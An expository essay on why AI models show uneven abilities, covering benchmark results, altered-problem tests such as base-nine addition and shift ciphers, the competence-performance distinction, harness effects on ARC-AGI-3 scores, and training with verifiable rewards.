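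In July 2026, Kimi (2026) published *BabyVision* scores for several models that could use the programming language Python. Claude Fable 5 scored 90.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 88.9% and Kimi K3 85.7%, close to the 94.1% that adults had scored without such tools. Six months earlier, the best model had scored 49.7%. Kimi ran these tests itself to promote its model, although two competitors scored higher. The questions have been public since January, so some of the improvement may come from training on them or on similar ones.

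Kimi didn't publish *BabyVision* scores without Python, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from Python. For ZeroBench, a much harder set of picture questions, it published pass@5 scores with and without Python. Python raised the five models' scores by 17 to 23 percentage points. The best model, Claude Fable 5, went from 23% to 46%.

Training on similar tasks has had mixed results. Chen and colleagues trained a small version of Qwen3-VL on 1,400 new questions of the *BabyVision* type, using verifiable rewards. Its overall score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, with large gains in completing patterns, but its score for tracking lines and paths fell slightly, from 10.8% to 9.6%. The researchers think this is because the training mainly encourages longer written reasoning, which does little to help with following a line.

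People often solve a maze by drawing on it, so Chen and colleagues also asked image generators to mark their answers on the pictures. The best of the three, Google's Nano Banana Pro, got 18.3% of 280 questions right. None of the three traced a correct path through any maze.

Basic perception was still unreliable in mid-2026. On PerceptionBench, Kimi's unpublished test of simple visual abilities, the five models scored between 47.2% and 59.7%. Kimi gives no human score, so people might also get some of the missed questions wrong.

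## Testing altered and unfamiliar problems

A model that has read a puzzle and its solution thousands of times can answer it from memory. Testers check for this by changing a detail or rule in a well-known problem so that the remembered answer is no longer correct. The model should do about as well on the altered version if it reasoned through the original, and worse if it relied on memory.

In an old riddle, a farmer has to get a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds him and one of the three. The wolf will eat the goat if he leaves them alone together, and the goat will eat the cabbage. The task is to find the smallest number of crossings, which is seven. He takes the goat over and returns alone, takes the wolf over and brings the goat back, takes the cabbage over and returns alone, then takes the goat over again.

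If the boat is changed to hold the farmer and all three items at once, the remembered answer is still seven crossings, but the correct answer is one. The new version is easier than the old one, so difficulty can't explain a model's answer of seven. The question must ask for the fewest crossings, however, because the seven-crossing plan would still be correct if the tester asked only how the farmer can get everything across.

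### Arithmetic in base nine

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, altered 11 kinds of task in this way. They had models judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, find chords on a guitar with a retuned string, and add two-digit numbers in unusual bases.

Base nine uses only the digits 0 to 8, so "10" means nine. In ordinary arithmetic, 57 + 26 = 83. In base nine, 7 + 6 is thirteen, or one nine plus four, so you write 4 and carry 1. Then 5 + 2 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 84. This is the procedure children learn at school, except that you carry at nine instead of ten.

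GPT-4, in its March 2023 version, got these percentages of sums right:

| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| Reasoning step by step | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Reasoning after 16 worked examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, while hardly anyone uses 9 or 11. When given no examples, GPT-4 did better in both base 8 and base 16 than in either base 9 or base 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10.

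A model might also fail because it has misunderstood the new rule. To check for this, Wu and colleagues added a simpler question to each task, such as which number comes next in base nine. GPT-4 got 90% of those right, so misunderstanding explains little of its 23.4% score on the main task. In another task, they rotated the compass directions by 180 degrees and asked for the positions of three objects. GPT-4 answered every check question correctly, but its accuracy with step-by-step reasoning fell from 98% with the usual directions to 9%.

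Wu and colleagues concluded that models reason and recite in varying proportions. They stressed that worked examples narrowed the gap without closing it, but the size of the improvement matters just as much. GPT-4's accuracy in base-nine addition rose from 38.6% to 88.4% with 16 examples, so the first figure badly understated what it could do. Linguists distinguish between competence, which is having an ability, and performance, which is showing it on a particular occasion. Wu and colleagues suggested that people have the competence to add in base nine but may need time to show it. GPT-4 might likewise have the competence but need examples to show it.

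### Common and rare ciphers

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of one turns "cat" into "dbu". The same procedure decodes all 25 possible shifts. Web pages mostly use shifts of one, which is the simplest illustration, three, which Julius Caesar used, and thirteen, which online forums use.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode 100 sentences in each of the 25 shift ciphers and told it which shift to undo. It decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of one, 76% with a shift of three, and at least half with a shift of thirteen. It decoded less than 3% with each of the other 22 shifts, including 2% with a shift of two. Someone who decodes by counting along the alphabet would not find a shift of two harder than a shift of three.

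When decoding shift ciphers, GPT-4 often replaced the hidden sentence with a more familiar kind of sentence. With a shift of twelve, for example, it decoded a remark about something not planned from the start as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Even with a shift of thirteen, its accuracy was 51% when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when the answer was an unlikely one.

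The same study includes a check on whether the rare version of a task is simply harder. GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order. With lists of numbers, it scored 82% in ascending order and 80% in descending order. The difficulty of working backwards could explain the gap for words, but not the similar scores for numbers. Familiarity accounts for both results, because web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as its reverse but mentions the two numerical orders about equally often.

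GPT-4 did better when it wrote out the steps. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), it scored zero on most shift ciphers with an ordinary prompt but averaged 32% when the prompt told it to decode letter by letter. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated part of the earlier study on OpenAI's o1-preview, a newer model trained to reason at length. GPT-4 had scored 76% at making acronyms from the first letters of words and 3% from the second letters, while o1-preview scored 100% and 99.9%.

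The gap came back when the researchers made the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was substantially better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. Its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also used far more tokens to make the unusual acronyms, even though it got nearly all of them right. A model can therefore score close to 100% on a test and still have a weakness that a harder test would reveal.

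The scores of later reasoning models still vary with how much reasoning they do. *A2RBench* (2026) tests models on abstract puzzles and measures how far scores fall when it replaces the puzzles' symbols. On 108 of the original puzzles, GPT-5 scored 38.0%, GPT-5.4 23.1% and GPT-5.2 17.6%. The two newer models used about 1,000 tokens per puzzle and GPT-5 about 3,200, so the ranking may reflect token use more than ability.

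### The kiwi problem

GSM8K is a popular set of primary-school word problems. To find out whether models had memorised it, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled each template in 50 ways, which made 5,000 problems, and tested 25 models. Of these, 21 scored higher on the original problems than they typically did on the new ones. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names, and adding steps lowered them most.

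In the best-known part of the study, they added a clause that has no bearing on the answer. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* quotes an example. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. How many does he have? Small kiwis are still kiwis, so the answer is

44 + 58 + 88 = 190

"GSM-Symbolic", a 2024 paper by Mirzadeh and colleagues, tested language models on school math problems with irrelevant details added. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. A model that treats every number as relevant subtracts the five and answers 185. Scores fell by up to 65% on problems with such additions, and the researchers suggested that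 the models were imitating reasoning from their training data and could not reason logically.

The evidence from the altered numbers is weaker than it first looked. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated that part with 20 of the models, leaving out OpenAI's. A model that struggles with one version of a problem will probably struggle with the other 49, so the 50 versions are not independent pieces of evidence. To account for this, the researchers drew 100 templates at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, 2,000 times over, and looked at how consistently scores changed. The change was statistically significant for only eight of the 20 models.

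They also found that the new problems contained larger numbers. To measure this, they added up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each problem:

γ = log₁₀ n₁ + log₁₀ n₂ + …

γ is about 3.4 for 44 and 58 and about 5.4 for 440 and 580, because each extra digit adds 1. Mirzadeh and colleagues chose number ranges close to the originals to avoid testing arithmetic, but the ranges were not close enough. Once Długosz and colleagues accounted for γ, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

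A non-significant result doesn't prove that a model performs equally well on both versions, since 100 templates may be too few to detect a small drop. The new analysis also didn't cover problems with irrelevant clauses, such as the one about kiwis. But it does undermine the claim that changing the numbers exposed a lack of reasoning in nearly every model.

### Making the comparison fair

A lower score on the altered version is evidence of memorisation only if the alteration made no other difference. Testers therefore need several controls:

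- The altered problem must be no harder than the original.
- People must take both versions, under the same conditions as the models.
- The wording must allow only one sensible reading, and the problem must have a solution.

Psychologists who study babies and animals spend years learning to design such controls, but The Yale Review notes that AI researchers have not generally adopted the habit.

The first control is easy to violate. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) reports that the reasoning models o4-mini and QwQ-32B were nearly perfect at predicting what a program would do after a change, but scored less than half on questions about what would have happened in an earlier run if something had been different. Suppose a program adds a hidden number to its input and turns 3 into 7. To say what it would have done with 5, a model must first work out that the hidden number is 4. The lower score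 might reflect the difficulty of this extra step.

Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, describes how earlier models seemed much worse than people at matching verbs to subjects in sentences like "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car." But only the people had received instructions. When Andrew Lampinen showed a 7-billion-parameter model two example sentences, it did at least as well as people.

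### The Illusion of Thinking

The most public argument over controls began in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues gave models puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A third peg is available for temporary storage. With N discs, the shortest solution takes

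2ᴺ − 1 moves

so ten discs take 1,023 moves and thirteen take 8,191.

Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models, such as DeepSeek's R1, with similar models that answer directly, such as DeepSeek's V3. On easy puzzles, the direct models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on harder puzzles, but both kinds scored zero on the hardest. The researchers took this collapse as a sign of a fundamental limit.

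*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that some of the results scored as failures of reasoning were not. (One of its authors credited Claude Opus with most of the writing.) Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. In the classic version with jealous couples, for instance, it is known that six couples cannot cross in a boat that holds three people. The marking program would have given zero to a model that correctly said so.

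Models can also write only a limited number of tokens. If each move takes ten tokens and the limit is 64,000, a full solution fits for twelve discs (40,950 tokens) but not for thirteen (81,910). A model that explained the method and stopped would again score zero, although it might easily have written a short program to print every move.

Small error rates also add up here, as they do in any long task. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, its chance of finishing without a mistake is

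0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 36% with ten discs, and 0.999⁸¹⁹¹ ≈ 0.03% with thirteen.

A graph of the model's scores would show a collapse, even though the model was as accurate on the last move as on the first. Few people could write out 1,023 moves without a mistake, and nobody would conclude from a mistake that they can't reason.

These objections do not excuse every failure. A ten-disc solution would fit well within the limit, so an illegal move in one is a real mistake. But the zero scores can't support a claim about reasoning in general, because the researchers had not separated the puzzles that models could not work out from those with solutions too long for them to write out and those that nobody could solve.

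### When people take the altered problems

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, supplied the control that many earlier studies lacked. They wrote 433 short everyday scenarios, many of which differ by a single word, and gave them to 142 people recruited online and 46 models. Each scenario has a blank and two possible endings. In one, a painting is north of Ali, who turns around, and the question is whether it is now north or south of him or her. It is still north, because turning around doesn't move the painting.

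People got 71% right, where guessing would get 50%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%. Changes that should not matter affected people and models in similar ways. For example, both did better when the thing to the north was a distant city rather than a nearby object.

In the most extreme example, researchers told people that coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, then asked whether the coffee would get warmer or colder. It would get colder, because it wasn't on the stove, and 79% of people answered correctly. When the researchers changed the coffee to stew, fewer than 1% said it would get colder.

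Carelessness explains only part of this. The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks or answered too quickly. They also tested a second group, reported in the paper as 70 people in one place and 49 in another, and repeated the questions each person had got wrong. People were about 3.8 times as likely to make an error the second time if they had made one the first time, and some wrote justifications for their wrong answers.

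The stew result may reflect how people read more than how they reason. A three-sentence story usually mentions a stove for a reason, and people heat stew on stoves, so many readers probably assumed that Ali was about to warm it. The question is a poor one by the strict standard of the third control. Yet people who made that assumption about stew mostly did not make it about coffee, which supports Studdiford and Lupyan's main point that a problem's content changes how people answer it even when its logic stays the same.

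Studdiford and Lupyan argue that if such errors proved models weren't really reasoning, they would prove the same of people. That seems right, because a drop in performance between two versions of a problem can't by itself distinguish human reasoning from a machine's. But the people in the study were answering brief questions online, and Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that someone who puts the painting in the wrong place can step back and see the mistake. Most of the models also had to answer at once, so the study mostly compares people's quick judgments with models' quick judgments.

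The most accurate models resembled people least, because they avoided mistakes that people often made. Gemma-4-12b, a small Google model, matched the human pattern of errors best and averaged only 61%. GPT-5.2 scored above the human average on the altered scenarios that weaker models struggled with, but models of its generation still gave different answers to the car wash question.

### Puzzles meant to be new

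Testers can also use problems that a model has not seen. The simplest way is to choose problems published after its training ended. The Yale Review reports that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems from before its 2021 cutoff and far worse on later ones, which strongly suggests that the earlier problems were in its training data. However, a new problem may still be similar to those a model was trained on.

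François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 to make the kind of problem unfamiliar too. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. For example, the shapes might fall to the bottom, or the largest might change colour. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and a single wrong square makes the answer wrong. The rules draw on ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry, so knowing many facts doesn't help.

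ARC-AGI-2, which the ARC Prize foundation released in March 2025, keeps the grids but often combines several rules or makes the rule depend on the context. The foundation included only tasks that at least two people had solved within two attempts. ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, has no example pairs. A system has to discover the rules and the goal by trying actions and seeing what happens, then use what it has learned on later levels. The score depends partly on how many actions the system uses compared with people, so a system that finds the solution only after thousands of moves scores very low.

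These are some of the scores that ARC Prize has published:

| Test | Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | OpenAI o3 (preview) | December 2024 | 75.7% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 98% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | about 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 54.2% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 77.1% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% |
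| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

The first test held out for about five years, the second for about one, and models made most of their progress on the third within six months. Each new version began by exposing a weakness that the previous scores had hidden. The o3 preview did well on the first set of grids, and a few months later the released o3 failed almost all of the second, although the format was the same and people could still do it. (The two were not quite the same model, and OpenAI had trained the preview on public ARC tasks.)

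These tests also become less novel over time. Developers can generate thousands of similar tasks for models to practise on, and a computer can check each finished grid or completed game, which provides a verifiable reward. ARC Prize keeps its scored tasks private, which prevents models from memorising the answers, but models can still become familiar with the format. A high score a year after a test's release is therefore weaker evidence that a model can handle unfamiliar problems than the same score in the first week.

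### One model, two scores

ARC Prize reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differed because of the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts during a test.

A language model has no memory of a game apart from the text it receives. Before each move, the harness sends it a record of what has happened, which grows with every action. Eventually the record becomes too long, and parts of it have to be shortened or dropped. If the record no longer includes, for example, the model's discovery that red squares are deadly, the model has to rediscover this, and the extra actions lower its score.

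ARC Prize treats every developer's model alike on its standard harness and uses those results to compare models. Its other harness, the Provider Adapter, let Astra use context-management features that OpenAI designed. With them, Astra's score rose by 37 points, more than the 32.5-point gap between Astra on the standard harness and Claude Opus 5 in July.

OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the test. That seems fair for the combination of model and software, and a customer who buys both has little reason to care which part supplies the memory. People who play the games can use their own memories, so a model whose harness loses track of the game has a handicap that human players don't. Like the worked examples in base nine, the better harness showed that the first score had understated the model's ability.

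The right figure for ranking models is 62.7%. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2% would mix differences between the models with differences in the software around them. A fair comparison at full strength would let each developer supply its own software. The like-for-like score rose remarkably, from 0.50% in March to 62.7% in September. The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% does not represent further progress, since both scores date from the same day.

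ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra had reached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at all kinds of tasks. The games test how efficiently a system learns the rules of a small, self-contained world. The system always finds out whether it has completed a level, while much unfamiliar work provides no such feedback.

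## Finding the cause of a failure

A model that gets a question wrong may lack the ability to answer it, or it may have the ability but fail to show it in the test conditions. GPT-4, for example, seemed bad at adding in base nine until it saw worked examples. If the ability is missing, the model needs more training, but if it is hidden, a better prompt may be enough.

### Competence and performance

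In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does with that knowledge. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip but still knows the past tense of "swim". In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that AI researchers should use this distinction as psychologists do when studying infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore had them watch puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated. The infants stared longer at the floating objects, which suggests that they expected unsupported objects to fall.

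Sometimes a fairer test confirms the failure. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers never learn to talk, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore placed a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He picked up some signs and short phrases but never learned the grammar. Because he failed without the physical obstacle, we can more safely conclude that he lacked the competence.

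Firestone recommends putting people and machines under the same limits, or giving each a version of the task that suits it. Andrew Lampinen's retest on matching verbs to subjects shows how much this can matter. After receiving some guidance, as the people had, the models did at least as well as the people, even on sentences more deeply nested than any the people had seen.

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) describe this bias as judging models by human standards without a reason to think those standards apply. It includes assuming that a failure always shows a missing ability, and dismissing a success because the model reached it in a way people don't. They point out that researchers often warn that a model can score well without having the ability being tested, but rarely that it can have the ability and still score badly.

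The main example is a dispute about analogy puzzles. If ABC becomes ABE, then MNO becomes MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places. Webb and colleagues found in 2023 that models could match or beat the average person on such puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse. Webb's team replied that the shuffled version also tests counting, because solving it requires counting positions, which models do badly without tools.

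The reply is reasonable, but one could excuse almost any failure by naming some side skill that the task needs, so the explanation should be tested. A tester could print each letter's position beside it so that the model doesn't have to count. If the model then solves the puzzles, counting was the problem, and if it still fails, counting doesn't explain the failure.

Comparisons can also go wrong when researchers measure other creatures or machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this "anthropofabulation". *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes how it might affect grammar tests if researchers expect near-perfect scores from models but overlook people's mistakes.

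Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, tested 30 questions from each of nine benchmarks on 117 people. On average, participants agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether remarks are supportive, agreement was 45%, below the 50% expected by chance. The official label for "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" was "unsupportive", but people gave it an average of 69 out of 100 for supportiveness. A model that agreed with most people would have been marked wrong. Most of these benchmarks cover matters of judgment, such as irony and dark humour, so the result doesn't cast doubt on answer keys in arithmetic.

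The opposite mistake is to infer human abilities from fluent text. The Yale Review notes that chatbots write smoothly and call themselves "I", which encourages people to think of them as individual minds. Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence* reports Rodney Brooks's related warning that one sophisticated performance is a sign of wider ability in a person but not in a machine.

Even a correct answer may not come from the ability it seems to show. The Yale Review describes a neural network that was highly accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from harmless ones. It was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because malignant lesions in its training data were often photographed with one.

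### Telling the causes apart

Several causes can produce the same wrong answer, but each predicts a different pattern of errors:

| Cause | Typical errors | Test that isolates it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens hide letters | Miscounting letters in words the model uses correctly | Type the letters separately | Spell the word out first, or run code |
| A common pattern overrides a stated condition | Giving the answer that fits the usual case | Remove the familiar detail and keep the condition | Have the model list the conditions first, or train it on exceptions |
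| Little training on the task | Failing rare versions more than common ones | Compare a rare and a common version of equal difficulty | Add worked examples or further training |
| Too little reasoning | More errors as the number of steps grows | Repeat the prompt with more reasoning | Raise the effort setting |
| An older or weaker model | Mistakes that the developer's best model rarely makes | Repeat the prompt on the best model | Change models |

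Each test needs many prompts and repeated attempts. It makes sense to start with the last two rows, since they require no new questions.

In 2024, chatbots became notorious for saying that "strawberry" contains two r's. It contains three, in the third, eighth and ninth places. Tokenising software might split the word into "str", "aw" and "berry", which contain

1 + 0 + 2 = 3

r's. But the model receives a vector for each token, not the letters inside it. To count them, it must have learned from its training text how each token is spelled, and writers seldom spell out common words. Someone who had only ever heard the word would have a similar problem.

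Typing "s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y" usually gives each letter its own token. If the model now answers that there are three r's, its earlier error came from letters being hidden inside larger tokens. A model that still answers two is either counting badly or repeating a remembered answer. Because so many people have discussed "strawberry" online, testing a less famous word, such as "refrigerator", which has four r's, helps rule out memory. Models that reason at length can fix the problem by writing out the letters before counting. The failure begins with the input, as does the loss of fine position when software cuts a picture into patches.

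The car wash question is the clearest case of a common pattern overriding a condition. Models had learned that people walk short distances, and they followed that pattern even though the car had to be brought to the car wash. According to *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, even in spring 2026 Karpathy complained that Claude Opus 4.7 could reorganise a 100,000-line program and still tell him to walk.

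Millière and Rathkopf describe how one process inside a network can interfere with another. Their example comes from small networks that researchers trained on clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour dial. The networks first memorised the sums in their training data and later developed a general method. For a while the memorised answers interfered with this method, and scores on new sums rose fully only after further training removed them. A network can therefore contain a correct method and still give a wrong answer. It is plausible, but still a guess, that the same thing happens in a large model with the car wash question.

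The specific wrong answer a model gives can help identify the cause of its failure. A model that still answers seven to the altered river puzzle is probably following the original puzzle's pattern, while a confused model might say three or five. The car wash question has only one possible wrong answer, so it can't distinguish these two causes.

More reasoning helps because a model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token. Theoretical work that Millière and Rathkopf cite shows that a single pass through the network cannot solve many problems that require a sequence of steps. Writing out intermediate steps gives the model more passes and lets it use earlier results.

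An experimental model called Huginn can repeat its internal calculation without writing anything. In one test question, a person making lamps out of glow sticks and jars had to buy bigger jars because the ___ were too big. After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", and after more it favoured "glow sticks". Its weights were the same throughout, so the wrong first answer didn't show that it lacked the knowledge.

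People also disagree about what AI can do because they use different products. In The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, Karpathy describes two groups misunderstanding each other in spring 2026. One had tried free versions of ChatGPT or its voice mode and laughed at the mistakes. The other paid for the best models and used them for professional programming, where the models could work for an hour on a large program without help. A screenshot of a silly answer is weak evidence about AI in general unless it shows the model and its settings.

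### A model that cannot solve the easiest puzzle

The effect of missing training data is easiest to see in a model whose data are all known. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small model from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid to put them in order.

Bhatia invented a language with 17 tokens: one for each of the 15 tiles, one for the empty square and a full stop to mark the end. A sentence begins with 16 tokens that describe the starting board. Each later token names the tile that slides into the empty square. He generated a million random boards, solved them with an ordinary program, and trained the model to predict the next token in those solutions.

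The model solved 2,998 of 3,000 new boards, and in 2,996 of them it made exactly the same moves as the program. It could not have memorised the answers, since the puzzle has

16! / 2 ≈ 10.5 trillion

solvable boards, about ten million times as many as it had seen. Yet when Bhatia gave it a board one move from completion, it made a few unnecessary moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It did the same with a board that was already solved. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

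Random boards are almost never easy. Bhatia puts the chance that one is within 20 moves of the solution at about one in three million, so a million training boards would contain an average of one-third of such a board. There is roughly a 72% chance that they contained none. Only two boards are exactly one move away, because only two tiles touch the empty corner of the finished grid. The chance that either was among the million is

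10⁶ × 2 / (10.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 1 in 5 million

The training data nevertheless contained many almost-finished boards, because every solution passes through one just before its last move. The model made that last move correctly in 2,998 test puzzles. But in training, these boards almost always came after a long series of moves and practically never at the start of a sentence. The boards that did start sentences were followed by many moves, so many moves were the likely continuation.

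This makes it hard to say whether the model "can" make the last move, because it can at the end of a long solution but not at the beginning of a short one. A person who understood the goal would make the move in both cases. Bhatia notes that the model fails on easy boards while solving hard ones, whereas people normally learn the easy ones first.

Adding easy boards to the training data should fix this failure, but someone has to look for it first. The model would have scored 99.9% on a test of random boards, and the failure would have gone unnoticed. A large language model is trained on far more varied material than this model, including many easy problems, so its gaps will be harder to predict. The puzzle shows that imitation alone can produce such gaps, but it does not show that imitation caused any particular mistake by GPT-6.2 Astra.

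### Why mathematics and programming improve fastest

Imitation is limited by the examples people have written down. Reinforcement learning lets a model practise beyond them, provided that something can score each attempt. Say a model tries a mathematics problem 16 times and gets it right four times. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25. One common method compares each attempt with that average:

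correct: 1 − 0.25 = +0.75  
wrong: 0 − 0.25 = −0.25

Training then makes the attempts that scored above average more likely and those that scored below average less likely. If all 16 attempts succeed, or all fail, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from them. Practice therefore works best on problems the model solves some of the time. Developers can produce huge numbers of these in mathematics and programming.

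To judge how tactful a memo is, people have to compare several drafts and choose the best, which is slow, and they disagree. Training on their choices rewards whatever impresses them, which may not be what makes a memo good. The Decoder reports that rumours of a "universal verifier" at OpenAI, which would have extended training with automatic checks to every field, had led to nothing concrete by spring 2026.

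Karpathy has made this the centre of his explanation for jaggedness. In Karpathy (2026), *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, he argues that traditional software automates what programmers can specify, while language models automate what people can verify. He adds that developers also have to choose to train on a task. The summary, which a language model drafted and Karpathy checked, gives a rough formula:

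capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

Nobody has measured these quantities, so the formula means only that a task may need all four. Economic value probably matters mainly because it attracts attention and data, in which case the formula counts it twice.

Karpathy gives the example of chess, which GPT-4 played better than GPT-3.5. He suggests that this may have been because OpenAI put many more chess games into the training data, not because the model had become more intelligent in general. Chess was just as easy to check before, so verifiability can't explain the timing of the improvement, though a decision about data could. The example therefore supports his point about developers' choices better than his point about verification.

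He also warns against thinking of models as animals. In *2025 LLM Year in Review* (December 2025), he contrasts human brains, which evolution shaped for the survival of a tribe, with models, which training shaped to imitate text, earn rewards in mathematics puzzles and win votes from users. He calls these models "ghosts". An earlier post, quoted in escarpment's *speaking with ghosts*, describes them as "a kind of statistical distillation of humanity's documents". The comparison gives a good reason not to expect models to have the same pattern of abilities as humans, but it doesn't predict which tasks a model will fail.

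It is less clear how far training with verifiable rewards improves other abilities. *The Jumping Reasoning Curve* (2025) compared OpenAI's GPT models with its reasoning models on picture puzzles, and later reasoning models such as o3 did significantly better. This may mean that training on mathematics and programming helps with other tasks. But the models also differed in other ways, and OpenAI may have trained the newer ones on similar puzzles. A clean experiment would be to take two copies of one model, train one with rewards for mathematics only, and test both on a very different task, such as reading maps.

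Training with verifiable rewards doesn't always improve a model, even on the tasks it practises. The small model that Chen and colleagues trained on *BabyVision* tasks became slightly worse at following lines. If a model matches a line to the right bin only by luck, the reward reinforces whatever it wrote before the guess.

### Whether models generalise worse than people

According to The Yale Review, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in autumn 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called the problem fundamental. Generalising means applying what one has learned to new cases. If Sutskever is right, uneven ability comes from how models learn, and fixing one weakness does little to fix others.

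The 15 puzzle supports him less than it seems to, because the comparison is unequal in the way Lampinen criticised. A million solutions did not teach Bhatia's model what a six-year-old could work out, but the child has spent years handling objects and knows what it means for something to be finished, whereas the model had been trained only on the puzzle. A fairer test would give people and a large pretrained model the same few examples of an unfamiliar game.

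Mollick is more impressed by how suddenly weaknesses disappear. On One Useful Thing, he borrows the term "reverse salient" from the historian Thomas Hughes, who used it for a single problem that holds back a whole technical system until engineers concentrate on it. Mathematics was an obvious weakness of language models and improved rapidly when AI companies worked on it. Image generation improved next, and in late 2025 Google's Nano Banana Pro could draw pictures with correctly spelled text. This also made models better at producing presentations. They were already good at summarising documents for slides but had to lay the slides out by writing code, and now they could draw each slide as a picture.

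These successes don't refute Sutskever, because a student who has to be taught every type of problem separately can still get full marks, and an examiner who sees only the final paper can't tell how much teaching it took. Both views predict that the next models will pass the car wash question and other tests that models famously failed, because developers know about them. The views lead to different predictions about problems that nobody has trained models to solve.

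If models generalise poorly, each new model should keep failing on new kinds of problem that people find easy, and every repair should need its own data. Progress should also remain slower where answers can't be checked automatically. If broader training is closing the gap itself, models should do better on new tests as soon as they are released, need fewer examples to learn a new task, and improve at tasks their developers never trained them on.

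The ARC results partly support both sides of the dispute. Success on one version did not carry over to the next, but the rise in scores after each release has become much faster. First-day scores are low partly because ARC Prize designs each version to expose what current models can't do. A better test would use tasks chosen without looking at any model's answers, and would record how much practice people and models each need to master them.

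More training of either kind may not fix one weakness. Mollick points out that models don't permanently learn from the tasks they do. A model that makes a mistake on Monday and is corrected can make it again on Tuesday in a new conversation. Software can save notes and put them back into the prompt, but this doesn't change the model's weights. Developers would need a reliable way to update a model while people are using it, and Mollick thinks this may be harder than researchers expect.

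## Deciding whether an IQ can be given

A model with several unrelated weaknesses is hard to sum up, which makes a single number such as an IQ appealing. A person's IQ depends on a comparison with other people and on the tendency of people who are good at one kind of mental task to be good at others. A claim such as "this model has an IQ of 130" assumes that the comparison and the tendency also apply to language models.

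### How a person's IQ is made

The first standardised intelligence test, the Binet-Simon scale, gave each child a mental age, the age at which a typical child does equally well. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) traces the term "intelligence quotient" to Stern, who in 1912 divided mental age by actual age. The quotient, multiplied by 100, is 120 for a ten-year-old who does as well as a typical twelve-year-old. The ratio only makes sense while people are growing up. It would give a meaningless IQ of 2,000 to a one-year-old chatbot that answered like a 20-year-old.

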